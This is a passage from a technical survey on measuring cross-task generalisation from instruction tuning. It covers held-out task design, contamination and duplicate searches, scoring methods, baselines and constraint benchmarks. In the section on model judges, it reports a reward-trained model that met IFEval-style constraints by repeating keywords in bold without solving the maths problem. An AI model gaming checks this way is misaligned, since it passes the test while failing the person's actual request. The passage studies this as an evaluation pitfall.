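Success on new examples of a trained task is ordinary supervised learning, so Iyer and colleagues count only the other two levels as cross-task generalisation. Which of those two matters depends on the claim. For a company that wants to sort its own customers' reviews, success on new review datasets is enough. The claim that instruction tuning teaches a model to do whatever a user asks requires results on wholly held-out categories.

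The breadth of the categories also matters. Iyer and colleagues merged near-identical categories, such as hate speech detection and toxic language detection, and used the broader category where their source collections disagreed. With narrower categories, they could have held out one kind of question answering while training on another that was almost the same.

### How the main studies hold tasks out

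Earlier work often called a dataset unseen if it was absent from training. For FLAN, Wei and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a dataset counts as unseen only if the tuning included no dataset from any task cluster it belongs to. They had to tune a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out, so FLAN's published scores come from several models. Developers would normally want to release a model tuned on every cluster, but such a model has no unseen-task score under this rule.

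T0 is a single model with four types of task held out:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, which means working out what a pronoun or phrase refers to
- sentence completion
- word sense disambiguation, which means deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

Webson and colleagues chose natural language inference because most people can do it without being taught. Their design takes less compute than FLAN's, and all the scores come from the same model. But it gives no evidence about summarisation or sentiment analysis as unseen tasks, because T0 was trained on both. They partly made up for this by also testing on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a community collection of tasks written to be difficult and new.

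For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues set aside 154 tasks from 12 categories for testing, 119 of them in English and 35 cross-lingual. They then removed every training task that came from the same source dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English tests and 1,271 for the cross-lingual ones. Separating tasks by category alone would have missed this overlap, because one dataset can supply tasks in different categories, such as answering questions about a passage and writing a question to fit a given answer. If the first is in the test set and the second in the training set, the model has already trained on the test questions and their answers, with the answer as input and the question as output.

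### Tasks that fit more than one category

Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. If they do, each follows from the other, so training on paraphrases might count as practice for natural language inference. Wei and colleagues thought the two tasks were too similar, so they left paraphrase datasets out of training when they tested inference, and left inference datasets out when they tested paraphrase. Webson and colleagues kept three paraphrase datasets in T0's training because inference only requires one sentence to follow from the other, not both ways. When one of them went through two inference datasets by hand, almost none of the positive examples were also paraphrases. They also cited earlier research in which training a model on a paraphrase dataset before an inference dataset gave worse results than training on the inference dataset alone.

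The first reason is fairly good, because a model that simply applied its paraphrase training to inference would answer "no" to most of the pairs where the answer is "yes". The second is weaker, because the model in that research was later trained on inference itself. T0 never is, so it might benefit from paraphrase data that a model trained on inference doesn't need. Neither reason addresses the format the two tasks share, in which the model sees two sentences and must judge how they relate. The obvious experiment is to tune the same model with and without the paraphrase data and compare its inference scores, but neither paper reports it. FLAN's choice is safer and removes only a few datasets from training.

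Question answering is harder to classify because a question can be about anything. ReCoRD is formally a question-answering dataset, but every question in it requires identifying what a phrase refers to. Webson and colleagues kept ReCoRD out of T0's training, but acknowledged that they couldn't inspect every dataset for hidden coreference or inference questions. The training data still included Quoref, whose creators describe its questions as "requiring coreferential reasoning". T0 was therefore trained on some coreference reasoning, though not in the format of the coreference tests.

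Webson and colleagues chose to sort tasks by format because they found the boundaries between kinds of content too blurred, though they agree that sorting by content makes more sense in principle. Sorting by format can separate tasks that all rely on common sense. FLAN puts COPA and Story Cloze (a test of choosing the right ending for a story) in a commonsense cluster, and when it tests that cluster, it also leaves reading comprehension with commonsense out of training. T0 classes the same two datasets as sentence completion, and it trained on Cosmos QA, which is reading comprehension of that kind. Under FLAN's rule, COPA and Story Cloze would probably not count as unseen for T0, so it is risky to compare the two models on them.

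He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, argue that tasks are the wrong unit, because people drew the boundaries between them and a model only receives tokens. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on examples from 1,600 tasks and tracked its loss on 225 others. The test loss fell faster when the training examples most similar to the test set came first than when they came last. Sorting individual examples by similarity also worked better than sorting whole tasks. They conclude that the generalisation is not truly zero-shot, since it relies on training examples that resemble the test.

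This result is less damaging to FLAN and T0 than it sounds. He and colleagues split their tasks at random, so many of the test tasks were probably very similar to training tasks. They also used one model and only a few runs, and they measured loss, which can fall a lot when a model learns only the form of the answer. Still, their result is a good reason to compare the examples themselves as well as the category names.

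### Searching for overlap

For OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues paired every training task with every evaluation task and computed the share of evaluation examples that had a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens) in common with the training task. They checked by hand the roughly 14,000 pairs where this share was above 1%. If training on one task would have given an unfair advantage on the other, they removed one of the two. They kept pairs that both drew on a broad resource such as Wikipedia but had unrelated answers, a distinction an automatic rule could not have made.

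Overlap with the pretraining data is a separate problem, since a base model may have memorised test items before tuning. Webson and colleagues searched for test examples in C4, the web text on which T5 was pretrained. They cut the examples into blocks of 16 tokens, looked for exact copies of each block, and inspected the matches. This method finds every shared passage of 31 tokens or more, because any passage that long contains at least one complete block, and it also finds some shorter ones.

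| Test data | Examples with a match in C4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 912 of 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 0 of 1,767 | 0% |
| Story Cloze | 3 of 1,871 | 0.2% |
| ANLI (inference), premises | 337 of 1,000 | 33.7% |
| ANLI, hypotheses | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| RTE (inference), premises | 329 of 3,000 | 11.0% |
| RTE, hypotheses | 156 of 3,000 | 5.2% |

The high figures for premises are mostly harmless. Premises tend to come from the web, and a model that remembers one can't tell from that memory whether a newly written hypothesis follows from it. The matching RTE hypotheses are largely short statements of fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France", so a model with good factual memory might gain a little. HellaSwag is the most worrying case, because the correct ending comes from the same web page as the scene. But T0 did badly on HellaSwag, so the matches can't have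 helped it much.

Contamination can also affect the model that an instruction-tuned model is compared with. OpenAI estimated that 57% of the test examples in LAMBADA, a word-prediction dataset, were in GPT-3's training data. Webson and colleagues suspected that this explained part of GPT-3's large lead on LAMBADA and left the dataset out of their evaluation.

### Instruction data before instruction tuning

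Both of these searches look for copies of test items, so they would not detect that a pretraining corpus contains many other examples of the test task, or thousands of questions in the format of the test. In 2021 such material was mostly in web text by accident. Developers now add it on purpose, usually in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data at this stage, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) includes such data in its description of the stage. The amounts vary. The mixture in *OctoThinker* (2025) is 1% instruction data and 10% question-and-answer data, and the rest is web text, while *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large new collection of instructions and responses covering dialogue, reasoning,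 mathematics and code.

A small amount of instruction data in pretraining can change a base model's scores considerably. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining a 1.9-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint in two runs of 50,000 steps each. The runs were identical except that one included 7% instruction data.

| Test | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data | Change |
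|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.75 | 51.21 | +7.46 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 43.61 | 52.41 | +8.80 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.75 | 59.57 | +16.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.81 | 28.89 | +16.08 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 | +6.09 |
| HellaSwag | 63.21 | 57.80 | −5.41 |

By the usual convention, both resulting models count as base models, and Li and colleagues note that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data. They released a full-size pair of models that differ in the same way, so others can easily study the effect. The table can't separate how much the model improved at science and mathematics from how much it got used to exam questions.

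### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found a way to separate the two, at least for multiple-choice tests. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation tasks during training, such as adding instruction data or question-answering templates to the pretraining text. Unlike contamination, this does not require test items to appear in the training data. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that it badly distorts comparisons.

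They evaluated 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices. Models with more pretraining compute score higher, so they fitted an equation that takes compute into account:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

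Then they fine-tuned every model on the same task data and tested it again. The data for MMLU were about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other datasets, and the data for GSM8K were about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones much less. The gap between the two groups shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant.

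A model's date is only indirect evidence of how its developers trained it, so the researchers also reproduced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the task data and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead over the older ones. Training both groups further on the task data removed the lead.

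Another experiment changed only the format. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag usually don't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability as a continuation of the text. MMLU lists the options with letters and has the model choose one. The table gives the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points, under each format.

| Test | As a continuation | As multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
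|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The questions are the same in every column, so memorised test items can't be the main explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily contain more knowledge. Holding out a subject such as law or medicine in an instruction-tuning study is therefore not enough to make a task unseen if the base model has already been trained on the test's format.

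Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task-specific fine-tuning before comparing them. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) similarly compares candidate models for coding agents only after identical supervised fine-tuning, because measurements on the base models did not reliably predict performance after post-training. This is a sensible way to choose a base model, but it can't support a claim about unseen tasks because it trains the models on the task.

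Earlier exposure to a task also distorts the measured gain. It can leave tuning less to add, but it can also make the gain look like generalisation to a new task. This may happen when the base model was already trained on the task but the test prompt doesn't elicit the ability until after tuning. Scores from before and after tuning cannot by themselves distinguish this from genuine transfer.

### Duplicates in different words

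Even searching for copies of test items is harder than it once seemed, because a training example can pose the same problem in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for such examples, known as semantic duplicates. The search covered all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data. They picked out the closest candidates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and had a language model judge a sample of them. They found duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

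These figures depend heavily on the judge. In a hand-labelled sample, it marked up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs as duplicates. With 100 candidates per problem, errors at that rate would produce at least one false match for nearly every problem. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors, but the "every problem" result is still less secure than it looks.

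The evidence that the standard checks fail is clearer. A 13-gram search, the method behind OPT-IML's check, removed 6.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP ones. The five methods run on CodeForces together removed only 10.87% of its duplicates, and the seven run on MBPP together removed 0.57%. Matching runs of words is still a good way to find tasks built from the same source text, which is what OPT-IML's check needed to do, but it can't find the same problem in a new wording.

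Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how much duplicates help. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and tested it on both halves. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. In a more realistic test, duplicates made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, and accuracy on the half that was not duplicated still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on examples that were similar to the test items but not duplicates made almost no difference.

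They call the effect shallow generalisation, because gains that reached new items from the same benchmark mostly did not reach related benchmarks. The evidence that gains did not reach related benchmarks is limited, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles they used as a comparison for MuSR, and a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. But the gains on the other half of MuSR are still a problem for anyone testing generalisation. They show that a model can improve on items that were not in its training data in any wording, because it trained on other items from the same benchmark. This is the weakest of OPT-IML's three levels of generalisation, and researchers who don't know that the training data contains those other items will mistake it for a stronger one.

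### What a valid test needs today

The rules from 2021 and 2022 are still needed for the tuning data. A study should hold out whole task categories, remove training tasks that share a source with a test task, and report each level of novelty separately. For borderline cases such as paraphrase and inference, tuning the model both with and without the doubtful data is better than arguing about definitions.

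Researchers should choose the base model as carefully as the task collection. Its training data should be public, so that others can search it, and should preferably contain no instruction data. Two candidates are the version of Li and colleagues' model without instruction data and Pythia, an older family whose pretraining text Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider unlikely to contain much test-task data. Both are weak by current standards, so results on them may not carry over to the best models. For a commercial model with undisclosed training data, nobody outside the company can establish that a common NLP task is unseen.

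Overlap checks should cover meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check for a small training set. It compares all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. This is manageable for about five million pairs, but not for trillions of tokens of pretraining text, where only a sample can be searched. Searching a sample can reveal duplicates but can't rule them out.

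Researchers also need to check whether a gain comes from familiarity with the test format. They can run the same questions as continuations and as multiple choice, and add a second benchmark that tests the same skill in another form. If a gain appears in only one format or on only one benchmark, familiarity is the more likely explanation. Writing new test tasks removes the risk that the model was trained on copies of them, but it doesn't rule out familiarity with the format if the tasks use the usual layout.

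A definition of "unseen" can also be too strict. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents learn from experience on business tasks, argues that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only be the reuse of a template, but if they are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement is uninformative. The benchmark puts five training tasks and five test tasks in each shared business setting. It spreads a set of rules over the training tasks, recombines them in the test tasks, and specifies which parts of the test rely on something the agent could have learned. Studies of instruction tuning have mostly relied on category labels instead of specifying how the training and test tasks are related. A failure on an unseen task would be much easier to interpret if researchers stated beforehand what they expected to transfer from the training tasks.

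## How to score the gain

After holding out a task, researchers still have to decide how to mark the model's answers, how to word the prompts and what to compare the score with. Each choice can change the measured gain considerably, and the choice of comparison can turn it into a loss.

### Marking the answers

Many NLP tasks have a short list of permitted answers. In rank classification, researchers compute the probability that the model gives each permitted answer as a continuation of the prompt, and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. OpenAI had used this method with GPT-3, and Webson and colleagues used it to score T0 on its 11 held-out datasets.

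This method is weak because a model assigns probability to particular words, while the test is about what the words mean. Suppose a prompt asks whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct answer is "yes". The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Continuation | Probability |
|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.15 |
| "yeah" | 0.10 |
| "that's right" | 0.10 |
| "it does" | 0.10 |
| "no" | 0.20 |
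| Anything else | 0.35 |

The affirmative answers add up to 0.45, more than twice the probability of "no". But rank classification compares only "yes" with "no", so it marks the model wrong. Wei and colleagues added the OPTIONS list to FLAN's prompts to avoid this. The list may also have widened FLAN's lead over its base model, which ran on prompts written for GPT-3, without the same list.

Answer length causes a similar problem. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score lower. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token scores about 0.001, while a three-token answer with a probability of 0.3 per token scores 0.027. Researchers can correct for this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, but Webson and colleagues left the correction out for simplicity. Leaving it out makes little difference when the options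 are "yes" and "no", but could matter when they are story endings of different lengths.

The alternative is to let the model write an answer and compare it with a reference. Wang and colleagues chose this method for Super-NaturalInstructions because it assumes nothing about the task and is closer to real use. The two methods can give very different gains. In the film-review example from the section on training, tuning moved probability onto the two labels without changing the ratio between them. Rank classification would show no gain, because "positive" is more probable than "negative" before and after tuning, but a test of written answers could show a large one. Reporting both scores helps to distinguish better judgement from a greater tendency to answer.

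Wang and colleagues scored the written answers with ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If that sequence has L words, the reference m and the answer n, then with equal weight on precision and recall the score is

100 × 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "The bomb exploded". The answer "The bomb has exploded" scores 86, and "The bomb was deactivated", which is wrong, scores 57. "It blew up" is right but scores 0.

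Such errors seem to matter much less when researchers compare whole systems. Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare model answers with reference answers for ten items from each of 60 tasks, and counted how often the workers rated the model's answer at least as good. Across several systems, this share correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998. On classification tasks, ROUGE-L also correlated with accuracy at 0.970.

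The 0.998 is good evidence that ROUGE-L ranks systems correctly, at least when they differ as widely as these did. It provides little evidence about individual tasks. In rewriting and error correction, most of the correct output is already in the input, so a model can score well by copying the input. If a ten-word sentence contains one wrong word, a model that copies it unchanged scores 90.

### Choosing the prompt wording

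A model tested on a dataset with ten templates gets ten scores, and researchers have to decide what to report. Wei and colleagues report the mean over all templates and the test score of the template that did best on development data. Their claim that FLAN beats zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets is based on the second figure.

The difference is large on CB, a small inference dataset. FLAN's mean score across ten templates is 64.1, with a standard deviation of 14.7, and the template that did best on the development set scores 83.9. GPT-3 scored 82.1 with 32 examples in its prompt. FLAN without examples narrowly beats few-shot GPT-3 if we use the best template's score, but trails it by 18 points if we use the mean. CB has only 56 evaluation examples, so each answer is worth 1.8 points.

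Picking a template by its development score requires labelled examples of the task, so the test is not fully zero-shot. Webson and colleagues therefore refused to do it. For each dataset they report T0's median score over all prompts, with the interquartile range (the distance between the upper and lower quartiles). For GPT-3 they had only the single score per dataset that OpenAI published, and they suspect that it came from the best prompt OpenAI found. If so, FLAN's comparison uses the best prompt for both models, while T0's puts the tuned model at a disadvantage by comparing its median score with GPT-3's best.

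FLAN's lead over zero-shot GPT-3 doesn't depend entirely on picking templates. FLAN's mean score across templates is also higher than GPT-3's score on CB, on RTE (another inference dataset) and in all six translation tests. Wei and colleagues also claim that zero-shot FLAN beats few-shot GPT-3 on ten datasets, but the CB results show that this claim is less secure.

To see how much GPT-3 depended on wording, Webson and colleagues ran it on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0. One prompt was identical to OpenAI's published prompt, and GPT-3 scored 58.8 with it, below the published 63.5. Its median score with the other nine was 52.96, barely above the 50 expected from guessing, and the interquartile range was only 1.28. FLAN's mean score on RTE is 78.3, which is 15 points above GPT-3's published score but 25 points above its median with those nine prompts.

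The rerun has two limitations. OpenAI had not said which of its commercial models was the one in the GPT-3 paper, so Webson and colleagues relied on an outside estimate. The prompts also came from the pool written for T0, and base models tend to do better with prompts that resemble web text. The result shows that GPT-3 responded poorly to ordinary requests about inference, but the model may still have been able to judge inference.

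The mean is the most relevant figure for someone who will write one reasonable instruction and use it. The median can stay high even when some prompts fail. If five prompts score 80, 79, 78, 77 and 30, the median is 78 and the mean is 68.8, but one user in five gets 30. Measures of spread can also be misleading. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult inference problems, some prompts did badly however many datasets T0 was trained on, so the spread grew when the other prompts improved. Publishing the score for every prompt, as Webson and colleagues do in their plots, avoids these problems.

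Adding solved examples to the prompt makes the wording matter less. With examples, FLAN's standard deviation on CB fell from 14.7 to 4.4 and its mean rose to 82.6. A zero-shot test will therefore usually need more templates than a few-shot test for an equally reliable average.

### Choosing the baseline

WebNLG is a dataset for turning lists of facts into sentences. In Wei and colleagues' results on it, the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The scores are ROUGE-1, which counts the single words that two texts share, and the FLAN figures are means over templates.

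| Model | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 13.9 |
| FLAN, no examples | 50.6 |
| Base model, three examples | 68.3 |
| FLAN, ten examples | 68.5 |
| Supervised model | 83.5 |

On this dataset, tuning gained 36.7 points when neither model had examples. But FLAN without examples was 17.7 points worse than the base model with three, and when both models had examples, tuning added almost nothing. The zero-shot comparison shows how much tuning helps a user who gives no examples, while the few-shot baseline shows whether tuning adds anything that a few examples would not have brought out anyway.

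To isolate the effect of instruction tuning, researchers need to compare the same base model before and after tuning. A comparison with a larger model such as GPT-3 can't do this, because GPT-3 also differs from both FLAN and T0 in pretraining data, and from T0 in architecture. That comparison is still useful for deciding whether a small tuned model can replace the larger one.

Two other baselines mark the low and high ends of the scale. A copying heuristic shows the score a program can get without understanding anything, and a supervised model trained on the test tasks gives an estimate of the highest achievable score. Wang and colleagues report both for their 119 unseen English tasks. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of the gap between the base T5 model and the supervised model that each system closes. This share is (s − b) / (u − b), where s is the system's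 score, b is the base model's score and u is the supervised model's score.

| System | Parameters | ROUGE-L | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | – | 14.2 | – |
| Copy the output of a demonstration | – | 28.5 | – |
| T5, base model | 11 billion | 30.2 | 0% |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | 5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 | 34% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 50% |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 | 72% |
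| Supervised T5 | 11 billion | 74.3 | 100% |

Tk-Instruct, a T5 model instruction-tuned on the Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks, closes 72% of the gap and beats InstructGPT, which is 16 times its size. This is strong evidence of cross-task generalisation because Wang and colleagues strictly separated training tasks from test tasks.

The 72% is approximate. Tk-Instruct and the baseline started from different T5 checkpoints, because the original T5 cannot continue text well and the baseline needed a version with extra language-model training. The supervised model trained on only 1,000 examples per task, so its score of 74.3 is an estimate of the ceiling, and more data might raise it. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on 20 items per task instead of up to 100. They also could not check whether InstructGPT's training data overlapped with the test tasks.

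Every prompt contained a task definition and two solved examples, and copying the output of one of the examples at random scored 28.5. T5, Tk-Instruct's base model, scored only 1.7 points more. Part of Tk-Instruct's gain may therefore come from learning to use the prompt at all, rather than from getting better at the tasks. GPT-3 could already use examples fairly well, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from it, scored only 7.1 points higher, while Tk-Instruct scored 31.8 points higher than T5.

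Copying scored even higher on the 35 tasks in other languages, at 50.3. On these tasks, GPT-3 scored 51.3, InstructGPT 52.8, and the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct 66.1. Without the copying baseline, GPT-3 would appear to do better in other languages than in English.

T0's 5% is hard to reconcile with its success on its own held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect prompt style, which is plausible because T0 trained on fairly short prompts without examples, while this test used long definitions followed by examples. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model partly support this explanation. On prompts with a definition and two examples, a version trained on definitions alone scored 46.4, while a version trained on the full format scored 54.3. That difference of about 8 points is much smaller than the 30 points by which T0 trails Tk-Instruct, although T0's mismatch was greater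 because its training prompts also differed in wording and layout.

The scoring method may explain some of the rest. Webson and colleagues used rank classification, under which T0 only had to assign the right option a higher probability than the others. Here T0 had to generate an answer that matched the reference's wording, so "They loved it" scores 0 if the reference is "positive". Running T0 on the same tasks with prompts in the style it was trained on, and scoring it both ways, would show how much prompt style and scoring method each contribute. Until that is done, the 5% is better evidence that T0 is sensitive to format than that it failed to generalise.

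### Constraints that a program can check

All of these methods assume a short reference answer. A request for a cover letter has many good answers, so word overlap with one of them is a poor measure of quality. Early tests of open-ended replies relied on human preferences or on another model as judge, which *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) describes as costly and hard to reproduce. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, which instead checks the parts of a request that a short program can verify. Each of its 541 prompts has one to three constraints, such as a minimum length, a required keyword or a reply in JSON (a standard data format). The constraints come from 25 templates.

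IFEval reports an instruction-level score, which is the share of constraints that the model meets, and a prompt-level score, which is the share of prompts on which it meets every constraint in the prompt. If a model had a 90% chance of meeting each constraint, independently of the others, it would pass about 73% of prompts that have three. Both scores have a strict and a loose version, which makes four scores in total. As *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) explains, correct JSON after the words "Sure, here is the answer:" fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

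Papers differ in which score they call "IFEval", so their numbers may not be comparable. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* reports the strict prompt-level score in its main text, *Instructions are all you need* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports the loose one, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four.

A high score on IFEval doesn't guarantee that a model can follow other constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The 8-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 3, an open model, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50 on IFBench.

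Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. But they also chose the new constraints to be difficult, so the drop in scores reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty. In another experiment, which isolates unfamiliarity better, they used reinforcement learning to train a model on IFEval's own constraint templates with different numbers. For example, the maximum number of sentences allowed ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range.

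Ren and colleagues trained small open models by reinforcement learning. Programs supplied the rewards for constraints that code could check, and a trained model supplied the rest. Their comparison is broader, covering IFEval and seven other benchmarks. Three of the seven appear here: ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in a request; AgentIF, which tests instructions for AI agents; and MultiChallenge, which tests conversations over several turns.

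| Model | IFEval | ComplexBench | AgentIF | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 12.9 |
| VERIF-8B | 87.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 43.6 | 45.9 | 42.8 | 12.0 |
| The same model after training | 65.2 | 48.6 | 48.2 | 13.3 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 | 68.5 | 57.4 | 21.4 |
| The same model after training | 87.1 | 71.1 | 63.5 | 28.7 |

An IFEval score alone is weak evidence that a model follows instructions in general. VERIF-8B, a small model specialised in following instructions, beats GPT-4o on IFEval but trails it by 17 points on ComplexBench. The smallest model gained 21.6 points on IFEval but between 1.3 and 5.4 on the other three tests. Gains are not always smaller on other tests, since the 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much on MultiChallenge as on IFEval.

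In the same study, supervised tuning raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's IFEval score only from 73.9 to 74.5, and lowered its score on CFBench, another constraint test, from 47 to 43. The choice of benchmark can also reverse a conclusion about training data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that selecting a small, high-quality subset of the training data improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but that training on the full dataset was better on IFEval.

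Another drawback of using constraint tests to measure the effect of instruction tuning is that they often lack a score for the base model. Pyatkin and colleagues list the base models' scores as unavailable because those models have no chat format. A published IFEval score therefore usually shows how well a finished model does, but not how much any one training stage contributed.

Newer benchmarks test a wider range of constraints. In IFEval and IFBench, each constraint applies to the whole reply, while *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on particular parts of a reply and on what it must contain. *MM-IFEval-Pro* adds Chinese because most benchmarks of this kind are in English. None of these benchmarks can use a program to check whether a cover letter is persuasive.

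### Model judges

When a program can't check the answer, researchers usually have another model judge it. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) scores IFEval and IFBench with a program, but uses GPT-4o-mini to judge FollowBench, which includes constraints on style and situation.

A judge can catch failures that a constraint checker misses. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a version of TÜLU 3 with rewards for meeting constraints, and its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2. In one example, the prompt gave the model a maths problem about a flower shop and asked for at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, without attempting the problem.

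When GPT-4.1 rated how well the replies answered the underlying request, it preferred those of the model from before this training. The comparison is somewhat unfair because GPT-4.1 saw the prompts with the constraints removed, and a reply that obeys an odd constraint will look worse to a judge that doesn't know about it. The score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges replies to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3, which is better evidence of a real loss. The MMLU score fell only from 68.7 to 66.4, so a knowledge test alone would have missed most of the loss.

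Judges tend to favour longer replies, so a tuned model that has only learned to write at length may appear to have improved. When judges compare two replies, the order can also affect the verdict, and running each comparison in both orders helps with this.

A judge may also be poor at recognising correct answers to NLP tasks. He et al. scored answers from three task collections with the reward model UltraRM-13B. It gave noticeably higher scores to one collection than to the other two, and its scores for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. Anyone who uses a judge to measure cross-task gains should first test it on answers known to be right or wrong, separately for each task.

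### Held-out loss

He and colleagues recommend a different measure, the model's loss on the correct answers to unseen tasks. They tuned LLaMA 2 on each of the three collections and tested it every ten steps. On Super-NaturalInstructions, ROUGE and exact match rose from about 15 to over 35 within the first ten steps, or 160 examples, and then fluctuated widely. The loss changed much more smoothly and reached its lowest point within 50 steps on all three collections.

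The loss should give a smoother curve because it registers any change in the probability of the correct answer, while exact match gives an answer either full marks or none, so a small change in probability can flip the result. But part of the difference comes from how He and colleagues ran the test. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.9, which is fairly random, and averaged over only 120 items. Always taking the most probable token and testing on more items would have made ROUGE and exact match steadier too.

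Loss is convenient for following one model through training, but it has serious limits as a measure of the final gain. It penalises a correct answer in unexpected words, as ROUGE-L does. Comparing loss between models that divide text into tokens differently requires a correction, and developers of commercial models often don't release the probabilities needed to compute the loss. Loss also falls when a model merely learns to give an answer, as in the film-review example.

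For tasks with a fixed list of answers, researchers can remove that last effect by dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed answers, and computing the loss from the result. In that example, the base model gave "positive" a probability of 0.2 and "negative" 0.1, so the result is 0.2 / 0.3, or 2/3. It is also 2/3 after tuning, so the adjusted loss is 0.41 both times and shows no gain. If the ordinary loss falls much further than the adjusted loss, most of the improvement is in giving an answer of the expected kind.

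## How large the gain is and what changes it

Published zero-shot gains from instruction tuning on unseen tasks range from zero to more than 40 points. T0 and FLAN in 2021 and OPT-IML in 2022 each compared a tuned model with its own base model on many datasets. Gains were largest where the base model responded badly to the prompt, and many of them shrink when the base model is given examples or a better prompt, with natural language inference the main exception.

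### T0 against its base model

T0's developers tested T0 and its base model, the 11-billion-parameter T5 with extra language-model training, on the same prompts. The table gives each model's median accuracy across prompts on 11 datasets, all from held-out types of task.

| Dataset | Guessing | Base model | T0 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze | 50 | 48.9 | 94.7 | +45.9 |
| CB (inference) | 33 | 33.9 | 78.6 | +44.6 |
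| COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 90.8 | +35.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 50 | 51.8 | 81.2 | +29.4 |
| ANLI, round 1 (inference) | 33 | 32.9 | 44.7 | +11.9 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50 | 50.7 | 60.5 | +9.8 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33 | 33.8 | 42.4 | +8.7 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50 | 50.2 | 57.2 | +7.0 |
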